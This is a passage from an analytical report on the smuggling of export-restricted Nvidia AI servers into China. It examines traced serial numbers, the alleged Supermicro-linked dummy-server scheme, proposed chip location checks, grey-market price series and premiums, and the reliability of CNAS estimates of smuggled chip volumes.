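It resumed three days later because Gigabyte checked its own records. The company said it had shipped the equipment in late 2025 to a Malaysian customer, which it did not name, and did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) ("GB300 Turns Up in Shanghai, Gigabyte Says It Is a Victim Too") adds that the rack was a sample machine and that Gigabyte had obtained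 a US export licence before shipping it. Voltgrid News notes that Gigabyte has not published the licence. Even a valid licence for Malaysia would not have allowed anyone to send the rack on to China.

This is far better evidence than a picture in a listing. Shuoyao was borrowing money rather than looking for customers, and a bank that lends 96 million yuan against one cabinet has good reason to check that it exists. Gigabyte had a strong incentive to say the number was false, but it confirmed the shipment, on a day when its shares fell by almost 6%.

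The claim that the rack is in Shanghai depends on the loan documents, and borrowers sometimes lie about collateral. In 2014, banks found that a metals trader had pledged the same stocks at the Chinese port of Qingdao for several loans. Somebody could in principle have copied the rack's number from a machine in Malaysia. Visiting Gigabyte's customer would help to check this, because if the rack were still there, the number in the loan documents would have to be a copy.

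If the documents are right, the case also weakens Jensen Huang's argument that Nvidia's systems are too big to smuggle, since this rack is the size of a cabinet. The case doesn't show who moved the rack. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg said it had no evidence that the company had shipped Nvidia equipment to the site.

Other loan records from the same data centre have no published serial number to trace. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) summarises a Reuters search of a credit registry run by China's central bank. The records do not show that the servers contained restricted chips, or when they entered the country. But there is a clue in one entry, which describes 128 servers with a total of 1,024 GPUs and computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 quadrillion operations per second. That is about 966 trillion per GPU, close to the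 H100's theoretical peak of 989 trillion and far above that of an A100 or H20. Perhaps somebody multiplied the H100's peak by 1,000 instead of 1,024.

The figure fits the H100, H200 and H800 equally well. The leases in the registry date from 2024, but if the servers held H800s bought before October 2023, they may have been lawful imports. A part number would have identified the model, and a serial number might have led to the first buyer.

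### Copied numbers and dummy servers

A serial number on a sticker identifies a machine only if the sticker belongs to that machine. In late 2024, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up in China*, which summarises a report by The Information. Like the merchants who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, an unnamed person close to Supermicro said that smugglers copied the serial numbers of real servers onto other machines before inspections. Five smugglers said that Supermicro's recent inspections had not caught them, but smugglers who had been caught would have been less likely to be interviewed.

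In March 2026, American prosecutors described something similar on a much larger scale. They charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of the company's Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The indictment does not name Supermicro, which is not a defendant. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

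To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. Some of the dummies were later used in a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Prosecutors say that before the inspection, Sun and another broker unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers on both the boxes and the machines, and then put the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

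Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) says the stickers came from genuine servers, which the prosecutors didn't say in their announcement. The difference affects what an outsider would find in China. If the defendants moved the original stickers, the real servers would have arrived without them. If they printed copies, the same number might appear in both countries.

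In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The article attributes its account of the dummy servers to the indictment, so the plea does not necessarily confirm every detail about the labels. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

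If the allegations are true, a photograph from the warehouse would have misled almost anyone, because the cartons were the manufacturer's own and any genuine serial number on a dummy would have passed a warranty check. A photograph of the real servers on their way to China would have shown only plain boxes. The surveillance pictures are more convincing than either, because investigators can establish which camera took them, where and when.

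An outsider who finds a serial number in a Chinese listing should therefore ask the maker whether anyone has recently seen the same number elsewhere. If an auditor recorded it in a Malaysian warehouse a month earlier, either the machine has moved or at least one of the labels is false. Either would be useful to know, but the outsider again depends on the maker for the information.

### Location checks in the chips

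CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers add software to verify a chip's location, so that owners could show that their chips were not in China. A chip with this software would be harder to fake with a sticker.

One proposed method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away (200 × 5 ÷ 2). Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 37 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear closer because the signal can't travel any faster. The method works only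 if nobody can extract the key, and it is too imprecise to distinguish nearby places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act, which its sponsors introduced in May 2025. The draft allows several approaches, including inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would make the choice, so the bill could become law without requiring any chip to transmit its location.

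In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 calls only for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. She says she has no legal background, but the Supermicro indictment supports her point, because the alleged staging took place before an inspection that the conspirators knew was coming. The committee's version would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

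Whether location signals are practical is still disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the tracking. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about his account. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the magazine also asked about Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence software. Monitoring software would do little against smugglers if operators can choose not to install it.

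On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's more cautious wording, that he had "signaled his support". Congress had not yet passed the measures.

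Even if the checks become law, they would apply only to chips exported after the requirement takes effect, so they would do little to help assess listings for hardware already on sale in Shenzhen. A newer chip that stopped responding might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off or in storage. If its serial number later appeared in a listing, the Commerce Department could compare the photograph with a list of missing chips. Independent researchers could do the same only if the department published that list, but publishing it would also show vendors which labels to hide.

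## What asking prices say about supply

Serial numbers and location checks help with only one machine at a time. Researchers mostly use prices to follow the whole market, because a vendor who hides every label will usually still state a price. A jump in price may mean that restricted chips have become harder to get, but prices would also jump if Chinese companies wanted more of them.

### Prices from 2023 to 2026

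Only a handful of news organisations have gathered prices themselves. Reuters did so in June 2023 and again in April 2026, when Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) asked four industry sources about B300 servers. Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China* repeats prices that the Financial Times published in July 2025, and Tom's Hardware repeats those it published in June 2026. TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted* repeats H100 prices for 2024 from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Caijing collected B300 quotes in the autumn of 2026. The most recent figures come from The Washington Post's quotes from Shenzhen and a South China Morning Post report, which Fang (2026) summarises in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* ("Nvidia Servers Said to Reach $3 Million on China's Black Market").

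In the table, "asking" covers both quotes for a particular machine and the going rates that traders described to reporters.

| Date | Product | Price in China | Kind of price | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 card | $20,000 | Asking | Reuters |
| 2024 | H100 server | 3 million yuan, falling to 2.7–2.8 million | Asking | UDN |
| Mid-May 2025 | B200 server | Over 4 million yuan | Asking | Financial Times |
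| July 2025 | B200 server | 3–3.5 million yuan | Asking | Financial Times |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | About 4 million yuan | Asking, as sources recalled it in April 2026 | Reuters |
| April 2026 | B300 server | About 7 million yuan | Asking | Reuters |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million yuan | Asking | Financial Times |
| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 yuan | Asking | Financial Times |
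| 8 September 2026 | B300 server, delivery in 4–8 weeks | 10.3 million yuan | Contract | Caijing |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server in stock | Over 17 million yuan | Asking | Caijing |
| October 2026 | H200 card | 437,350 yuan | Procurement award | University notice |
| Late November 2026 | B300 server | $3–3.4 million | Asking | The Washington Post |
| Early December 2026 | B300 server | About 22 million yuan | Asking | South China Morning Post |

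There is no confirmed paid price in the table. The contract and the procurement award come closest.

Even a reported payment may not be the full price. ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* mentions a payment of about $3 million through an escrow account for the Shenzhen vendor's early-2025 order of over a dozen Blackwell servers. If that were the full price, each server would have cost less than $250,000. But Financial Times figures from July 2025 imply that a B200 server cost roughly $280,000 to $330,000 even in the United States. The $3 million was therefore probably a deposit, and dividing it by the number of servers would understate the price.

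### Making prices comparable

Currency conversion alone can introduce large errors. Tom's Hardware converts 600,000 yuan for an A100 server into $82,000 in one sentence and $67,000 a few lines later. The price was $88,000 at the spring 2026 rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* and Tom's Hardware both give 130,000 yuan as the top price of an RTX PRO 6000, but one converts this to roughly $18,000 and the other to $14,500. Keeping the series in yuan and converting once, at the exchange rate of the day, is safer.

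Prices can appear to rise when a quote without tax is compared with a later one that includes it. In early August 2026 a man whom Caijing calls Li Ling, who works for a chip-services company, put the price of a B300 server for later delivery to Shenzhen at $1.35 million, or about 9.06 million yuan. On 8 September he sent the magazine the contract, which was for 10.3 million yuan including tax. Caijing describes this as a rise of a million yuan in a month but does not say whether the August price included tax. If it didn't, the price rose by less than 1%, because adding China's standard 13% value-added tax (VAT) to 9.06 million yuan gives 10.24 million.

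A Chinese company that charges VAT to its own customers can usually reclaim the VAT it pays on purchases, so the tax may not matter to it. But it needs a valid invoice to reclaim the tax, and a smuggler may be unable to provide one.

The configurations also have to match. The Financial Times figure for June 2026 is for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server, while the other reports cover machines from any maker. The September contract specifies "B300 (3T)", which presumably means three terabytes of main memory. The amount of memory used to be a minor detail, but the 2026 shortage made memory expensive. Amir (2026), in *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*, reports price increases of up to 45%, some of them months after customers had signed.

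Asking prices also depend on the delivery date. In September, the asking price for a B300 server in stock was over 15 million yuan, nearly 50% more than the contract price for later delivery. The penalty clauses help explain why a buyer would pay so much to avoid a short wait. A seller who delivered late owed the buyer 5% of the contract price, while one who sold the server to somebody else owed 30%, or 3.09 million yuan, plus a refund with interest. A seller who broke the contract and sold at 15 million yuan could pay the penalty and still make about 1.6 million yuan more than by honouring the contract, before interest.

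The broker Zhou Zijie told Caijing that the B300s in stock had reached the market through broken contracts of this kind. Buyers who pay the higher price are therefore paying partly for certainty of delivery. A signed contract is not always a better guide to the market than an advertisement, since the September seller already had a reason to default on the day of signing.

An American price normally includes a warranty, and a grey-market server has none from Nvidia. If the warranty made up a tenth of a $600,000 price, the hardware alone would cost $540,000. A Chinese price of $3 million would then be 5.6 times the American price of the hardware, compared with five times the full price.

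### How large is the B300 premium?

In late November 2026, Ferreira put the Chinese markup at "5x to 6x", based on The Washington Post's quotes and its US price of $500,000 to $600,000. The South China Morning Post gave a US price of $770,000 to $1.2 million. The markup is the Chinese price divided by the foreign price, so the choice of foreign price affects it far more than the differences among Shenzhen vendors' prices.

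| US price | Premium at $3.0 million | Premium at $3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (The Washington Post, low) | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| $600,000 (The Washington Post, high) | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| $770,000 (South China Morning Post, low) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| $1.2 million (South China Morning Post, high) | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The Post's US price looks out of date. Pan and colleagues reported about $550,000 in April, up from $500,000 in late 2025, and server makers have raised their prices substantially since then. A 45% increase would bring that to just under $800,000, close to the bottom of the South China Morning Post's range. The top of that range is harder to explain, though it may include more memory or a surcharge for quick delivery. A premium of around four times is therefore easier to defend than five or six.

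Rounding also affects the premium. Fang gives the Chinese price as $3 million, but 22 million yuan is nearly $3.3 million at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate behind Caijing's conversions. Using the higher figure would raise the premium from 3.9 to 4.3.

The premium has grown, though not steadily. An H100 server cost 1.4 to 1.5 times the official price at the 2024 peak, and a B200 server cost about 1.5 times the US price in July 2025. In late 2025, a B300 server cost 4 million yuan (about $570,000), only 1.14 times the US price that Reuters gives. By April 2026 the ratio had risen to 1.9.

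The late-2025 premium is suspiciously low, because after 13% VAT almost nothing remains to pay a smuggler. Either the sellers were avoiding tax or the true US price was below $500,000. The Financial Times reported a US price of nearly $400,000 as late as June 2026, which would make the late-2025 premium about 1.4.

### What makes up the Chinese price

Traders buy where goods are cheap and sell where they are expensive, which economists call arbitrage. For a smuggled server, the price in China breaks down roughly as follows:

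Chinese price = foreign price + tax + cost of moving the goods + payment for risk + scarcity profit

The first four terms cover what a trader needs to make the deal worthwhile. Anything above that is scarcity profit, and it should attract other traders, who bring in more servers until the price falls. A large scarcity profit can last only if something limits how many servers get through, such as a lack of foreign suppliers willing to deal with smugglers.

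An outsider can currently estimate the foreign price only to within a factor of about two. The tax rate is public, but an outsider can't tell whether anyone paid the tax. Buyers and sellers do negotiate over it. In the Hong Kong deal for AMD servers that the broker Zhang Yilin worked on, the seller offered to cover only 10 of the 13 percentage points, and the two sides haggled over the rest.

Moving a server costs little compared with its price. Zhang says he brought one B300 server from Japan in March 2026 and another in April. He didn't know what they were worth and suggested a fee of 10,000 yuan, and his contact asked whether he meant dollars. Even $10,000 would have been about 1% of the Shenzhen price at the time. Brokers' commissions are also small. Zhou expected about 33,500 yuan per server.

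The payment for risk is hidden, but part of it can be estimated. If a share *q* of shipments is lost, a trader has to buy 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) servers for each one that arrives. Losses therefore add *q* ÷ (1 − *q*) times the foreign price. That is 11% of the foreign price if 10% of shipments are lost, and 100% if half are lost, as prosecutors allege happened in the Florida case. This estimate excludes payment for the risk of prison, which has no published price.

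These terms can be applied to a B300 server at $3 million. A foreign price of $800,000 leaves $2.2 million. If the Chinese price includes VAT, the tax takes about $345,000. Transport and commissions might take $20,000. That leaves roughly $1.8 million for risk and scarcity together. Even if half of all shipments were lost, the losses would account for only $800,000 of it. The remaining $1 million covers legal risk and scarcity profit, and price data cannot divide it between them. (With a foreign price anywhere from $500,000 to $1.2 million, the $1.8 million becomes $2.1 million or $1.4 million.)

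The same calculation gives a very different result for 2024. An H100 server at 3 million yuan cost about $420,000. Subtracting the official price of about $290,000 and tax leaves about $80,000, just under a fifth of the $420,000. This roughly agrees with TweakTown's report that dealers made profits of 10–20% after shipping and tariffs.

In 2024, H100 servers cost 2.7 to 2.8 million yuan on the mainland when the price in Hong Kong was 2.6 million. The 4–8% gap was smaller than the VAT alone, so at least some sellers were probably not paying it, and moving a server from Hong Kong to the mainland must have been cheap. Most of the markup had arisen before the servers reached Hong Kong. Repeating the comparison in 2026 would be very useful, but it would require Hong Kong and Shenzhen quotes for the same model on the same day.

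### Why a price rise has more than one explanation

Suppose Chinese buyers will spend 4 billion yuan a month on B300 servers whatever the price, and 1,000 servers arrive each month. Each server then sells for 4 million yuan. The price doubles to 8 million if a crackdown halves the arrivals, but it also doubles if 1,000 servers keep arriving and buyers double their spending. A researcher who sees only the price cannot tell whether 500 or 1,000 servers arrived.

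Other data can narrow this down. The table gives the usual pattern for three causes, all of which raise the price in China.

| Cause | Sales volume in China | Waiting time | Rents in China | Prices and rents abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips get through | Falls | Longer | Rise | Steady |
| Chinese demand grows | Holds or rises | Longer | Rise | Steady, or up a little |
| Chips are scarce worldwide | Holds or falls | Longer | Rise | Rise |

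Comparing GPU rental prices in China with those abroad helps separate local causes from worldwide ones. Waiting times and Chinese rental prices alone don't distinguish tighter smuggling routes from growing demand. Sales volume does, but traders have more reason to hide it than any other information.

### The H20 ban of 2025

The April 2025 ban cut off a very large legal supply of chips. Fortune (2025) cited analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024, or about $3 billion a quarter. One would expect some H20 buyers to turn to smuggled chips and push up their price.

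The price of a B200 server, by contrast, fell from over 4 million yuan in mid-May to between 3 and 3.5 million in July. Over roughly the same three months, traders sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips, about a third of the quarterly value of the lost H20 shipments. One middleman compared the trade to a seafood market, with plenty on offer. The falling price, large sales and ready stock suggest the supply of B200s grew faster than demand. The ban closed the legal route, but a researcher watching B200 listings would have seen restricted chips becoming easier to buy.

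In July the US decided to allow H20 sales to China again. According to Notebookcheck, resellers then sold fewer B200s while customers considered the legal chip. Sales and prices fell together, as they would if demand had weakened. Because the July price range appeared after the US decision, it is unclear how much of the price drop came from new supply and how much from customers waiting.

The first B200 price dates from mid-May, a month after the ban, so the test also has no pre-ban price for comparison. New products tend to start out expensive and get cheaper as more arrive, with or without a ban.

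### The crackdown of 2026

Reuters's sources attributed the near-doubling of B300 prices by April 2026 to demand and to the crackdown on smuggling, especially after American prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder in March. On demand, Pan and colleagues cite Morgan Stanley figures that Alibaba's Qwen models and those of the AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu were processing up to six or seven times as much text in February and March as in December.

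The timing supports the crackdown explanation, since the sharpest rise followed the charges. Rents support it too. The Financial Times found in June that renting a GPU in China cost at least as much as in the US, whereas plentiful smuggled chips had previously made it cheaper. Worldwide demand would have raised rents in both countries without removing the Chinese discount.

The Reuters figures allow a rough check of this. In April, rents reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, presumably for a whole eight-GPU server, or about $4.76 per GPU per hour. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hourly rent of a B300 rose steadily from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to an index from the New York start-up Liquid Compute. The highest Chinese rent in April was therefore near the bottom of the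 index's range for that period. Long contracts usually cost less per hour, but the comparison is consistent with the Chinese discount having disappeared between April and June.

Prices for the A100, the oldest chip on the market, suggest strong demand. A100 servers rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, a steeper increase than for the B300. Many of these servers had been in China legally for years, so arrests in Taiwan or Malaysia could not remove them from the market. Some buyers presumably settled for an A100 because they couldn't get anything newer, so the crackdown may have contributed indirectly to the increase. But it would be surprising for the price of a chip launched in 2020 to triple without strong demand for computing power of any kind.

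The Liquid Compute index, which rose by about 70% in the year to October, gives an estimate of the worldwide part of the increase. Over a similar period, the price of a B300 server in China rose from about 4 million yuan to more than 17 million. If purchase prices had followed worldwide rents, they would have reached about 6.8 million. The remaining factor of 2.5 must have come from conditions in China or on the routes into it, or from buyers paying extra for immediate delivery.

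It is still unclear how much of the price change came from supply and how much from Chinese demand. None of these reports gives a sales total for 2026 to compare with the $1 billion from 2025. It is fair to say that the crackdown made restricted chips harder to get than they would otherwise have been, but the prices do not show that fewer of them arrived in 2026 than in 2025.

### The resale wave of November 2026

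November provides a cleaner test because prices inside and outside China moved in opposite directions. On 16 November the US announced the rule against renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. It took effect three days later. Data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries that supply Chinese customers on a large scale now needed licences to buy advanced American chips.

Providers suddenly had to find other customers for computing power that Chinese companies had been using or were about to use. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said Asian data centres had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, was among those who told CNBC about the offers of thousands of B300s, and he attributed the surge directly to the rule, according to Stan. By 24 November the B300 rental index had fallen 7%, to $7.19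 an hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* calls the situation a "sudden overhang of supply".

In China, B300 rental prices rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, and resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had sold out. Fang reports that buyers who wanted something in stock had to take an H200, an H100 or even an A100.

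A worldwide shortage can't explain why the Chinese price stayed high, because rents abroad were falling. The gap between Chinese and foreign prices widened, so under the arbitrage relation, the cost and difficulty of getting a server into China, or the scarcity profit on it, must have grown.

The rule probably raised prices in Shenzhen mostly by increasing demand. Chinese companies that had been renting computing power in Malaysia started looking for it in China, which left a surplus in Malaysia and added to the shortage at home. That could raise prices even if as many smuggled servers arrived as before. Supply may have tightened too, since Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, some of which are on the smuggling routes.

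However, the rule does not explain most of the high price. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a B300 server already cost $2.8 million on 9 November, a week before the announcement. The later quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million were 7–21% higher, a gap that could come from different reporters talking to different vendors. Nvidia was also already setting its partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, so some of the pressure on overseas data centres predated the rule.

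Despite the resale wave, new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks, according to Stan, citing the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. The surplus consists of machines that were in the wrong place when the rule changed, so it doesn't mean that Nvidia's chips are plentiful everywhere.

Owners of B300 servers abroad, each worth perhaps $800,000, now know that Shenzhen vendors are asking $3 million. If smugglers can still move servers in four to twelve weeks, the delivery times in Caijing's article, some of the surplus should reach China by February 2027 and prices there should ease. If the surplus persists abroad and the Chinese price stays above 20 million yuan, the smuggling routes are probably blocked. This test may be imperfect, because the affected data centres have 90 days to obtain licences, and those that succeed may stop selling.

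### Biases in asking prices

All these comparisons depend on asking prices being close to what buyers pay. Bait offers lower the average asking price, but several other sellers' practices raise it, and those probably had the larger effect in the autumn of 2026.

A vendor who doesn't want to sell, or has nothing to sell, may name a very high price instead of refusing. If the B300 really had sold out in Shenzhen by December, hardly anyone could have bought one at the 22 million yuan asking price. Reasonably priced servers also sell quickly and disappear from the listings, while overpriced ones stay up for weeks, so a researcher who collects every visible offer on one day will find too many overpriced servers. Each broker adds a margin, so a reporter at the end of a long chain of brokers hears a higher price than the owner asked for.

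Rents provide a rough check on asking prices. At April's price and top rent, a buyer who leased out a B300 server would have recovered the purchase price in about 37 months, before electricity and other costs. At 22 million yuan, recovering the price in the same time would require a rent of almost 600,000 yuan a month, or about $15 per GPU per hour, twice the November index. Unless Chinese rents have risen to that level, either people paying 22 million yuan have some reason other than rental income, or few people are paying that price.

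The quoted price may also leave out a condition. Zhou once found an owner with a single B300 server in a warehouse near the Futian border crossing. The owner would sell it only to a buyer who also agreed to buy eight more for later delivery. At September's prices, the nine machines would have cost about 97 million yuan. A listing for the single server at 15 million yuan would have been accurate, but a buyer who wanted only one could not have bought it.

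Headlines tend to use the highest figure. The A100 server is said to have tripled in price, but this compares a starting price of "about" 200,000 yuan with a current price of "as much as" 600,000. The reported rise in the RTX PRO 6000, from roughly 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000, also relies on a maximum. The shop on JD.com was asking 76,999 yuan for the desktop card in mid-May 2026, so either the price rose sharply within weeks or many cards were selling well below the maximum. Leiphone's *B300半年涨三倍* (2026) ("B300 Up Threefold in Half a Year") is also ambiguous, because 涨三倍 strictly means a rise of 300%, to four times the old price, but writers often use it for a tripling.

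There are also far fewer independent observations than articles. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) ("Nvidia AI Chip Prices Double on Black Market"), TechSpot and Tom's Hardware repeat the Financial Times' June 2026 prices, while Notebookcheck and DIGITIMES repeat its July 2025 prices. Ferreira and Stan repeat the Washington Post quotes. The original reports also rely on few people. Reuters had four sources for the Chinese price in April and two for the American one.

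Even separate investigations may not be fully independent. Reuters and the Financial Times both put the earlier B300 price at 4 million yuan, but both relied on anonymous traders recalling the price from several months before. Those traders could have been the same people, or members of the same chat groups. They may also have an interest in the answer, because anyone holding B300 servers would gain from an article saying that the price has doubled.

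A better series would use weekly quotes from the same vendors for the same configuration, with tax and delivery stated. It would include the median quote and the number of replies as well as the highest quote, and record when a vendor declined to give a price. If quoted prices rise while fewer vendors are willing to quote, supply may be shrinking. If the number of quotes rises too, more people, or at least more brokers, are offering servers.

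## Estimating chip numbers from listings

Prices and the number of quotes can show which way the market is moving, but not how many chips are involved. The best-known estimates start from the stock that vendors advertise, or from the number of vendors and the amount each sells.

### 100,000 chips on offer

CNAS put the total stock implied by its 132 listings at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Its published averages reproduce that figure:

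57 server listings × 1,200 GPUs = 68,400

75 card listings × 400 GPUs = 30,000

Total = 98,400

Only some Tieba posts stated how much stock the vendor had, and no listings elsewhere did. CNAS appears to have applied the averages from those posts to all 132 listings, because the total comes to about 100,000 only that way. A Taobao shop offering a single H100 card would then count as 400 cards. Vendors who mention a quantity are also likely to have, or claim to have, more than those who don't.

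The averages look high when converted into money. The average server listing, at 1,200 GPUs, would amount to 150 servers. An H100 server cost 2.7 to 2.8 million yuan after prices fell in 2024, so those servers would be worth more than 400 million yuan (about $57 million). The vendors who spoke to The Wall Street Journal that year mostly described receiving dozens of chips a month. A few distributors do work on the larger scale, but it would be very surprising if 57 listings were each backed by that much stock. Many of the quantities were probably what the vendor hoped to find for a big customer.

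Multiplying an average by 57 also multiplies any error in it. Suppose the average of 1,200 came from ten server posts that listed 12,000 GPUs in total. If one post listed 8,000 and the other nine listed 4,000 together, leaving out the large post would cut the average to 444 and the total for all 132 listings from 98,400 to about 55,300. That one post would therefore add about 43,000 GPUs to the estimate, more than five times the number its author claimed to have.

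Several brokers offering the same goods would also inflate the total. Suppose instead that three of the ten posts offer the same 2,000 GPUs. The ten posts then describe eight separate lots totaling 8,000 GPUs, not 12,000. If duplicates are equally common among the other server listings, the server total falls by a third, from 68,400 to 45,600. Correcting the average to 1,000 GPUs per lot but still multiplying by all 57 listings would give 57,000, which removes only half of the error.

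Using the median listing would reduce the effect of one huge claim. But multiplying the median by the number of listings does not give a total, because a few large vendors may really hold most of the chips.

The number 100,000 appears twice more in the CNAS paper, which can make it seem better supported than it is. A Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China, and CNAS concluded that smugglers had more likely than not brought in over 100,000 restricted chips that year. The earlier figure is for goods on offer on one date, the founder's is for H100s in the whole country, and CNAS's is for imports over a year. The first two are also hard to reconcile, because if the founder's figure was about right and 100,000 H100s were for sale, hardly any were in use.

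### From goods on offer to yearly sales

A bakery with ten loaves on the shelf may sell ten a day or ten an hour, and counting the loaves once won't show which. In a steady market, where goods arrive as fast as they sell, the two quantities are linked by a simple formula:

goods on offer = yearly sales × average time on sale, in years

CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. With 100,000 on offer, the average chip would have been on sale for 100,000 ÷ 140,000 = 0.71 years, or more than eight months. But traders told reporters that year that they could deliver within weeks.

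A short delivery time doesn't mean the chips were on sale only briefly, since a vendor could deliver quickly from stock it had held for months. But vendors had good reason not to hold stock that long, because H100 servers lost 7–10% of their price in China during 2024. Many sellers also took preorders, which they wouldn't need to do if they had months of unsold stock.

The market was growing, so December sales were above the yearly average. Epoch AI estimates that about 33% of 2024's smuggling took place in the last quarter, and at that pace the wait shortens to just over six months. But the CNAS search covered only H100s and H200s, while about a third of the chips in its yearly estimate were older A100s. Excluding the A100s as well lengthens the wait to between nine and ten months.

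If chips sold within four weeks, yearly sales of 140,000 would require only about 11,000 on offer at any time. With 100,000 on offer, a four-week wait would imply sales of 1.3 million a year, far above the top of CNAS's range. The most likely explanation is that most of the advertised chips were not separate chips already in China. Vendors were probably offering chips that they could order, that other vendors were also offering, or that nobody had.

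Checking the same listings regularly could in principle show how long goods stay on sale. But vendors often leave a listing up and restock, so a six-month-old listing may have sold out ten times. A listing can also disappear without a sale. Listings for a single identifiable server, with a serial number or a distinctive photograph, would give the best measurements, though they are probably not typical of the trade.

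### The vendor model

CNAS derived its estimate of 140,000 chips from the number of vendors and the number of chips each one sells, not from advertised stock. It multiplied the two in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The range for vendors is 38 to 150, roughly half to double the 70 or so that both CNAS and the Journal had found. The range for sales is 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor per month.

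For ranges this wide, a sensible midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

√(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5 vendors

√(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130.4 chips a month

75.5 × 130.4 × 12 ≈ 118,000 chips a year

The published median is higher partly because CNAS allows a 20% chance that smugglers were also using cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. It assumes between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them on to China. The midpoints give about 63,000 additional chips, which a count of vendors would miss. CNAS gives a further 5% of the weight to the possibility that the whole approach is wrong.

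The sales range is the weakest part of the model. CNAS derived an average from news reports of about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of the range. With 75.5 vendors, that average gives about 15,000 chips, an eighth of the midpoint result. Counting only the 25 vendors that the Journal's reporters had contacted gives 5,000.

CNAS had reasons to choose a higher estimate. Reporters had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and the largest of these equals a year's sales by 24 vendors at 200 each. CNAS also thought the press might have missed the most professional smugglers. But journalists are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, as CNAS acknowledges, so news reports may exaggerate what an ordinary vendor sells. The 2024 evidence doesn't settle whether the true number is closer to 15,000 or 118,000. Later cases favour the higher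 figure because they show that a few vendors sell thousands of chips.

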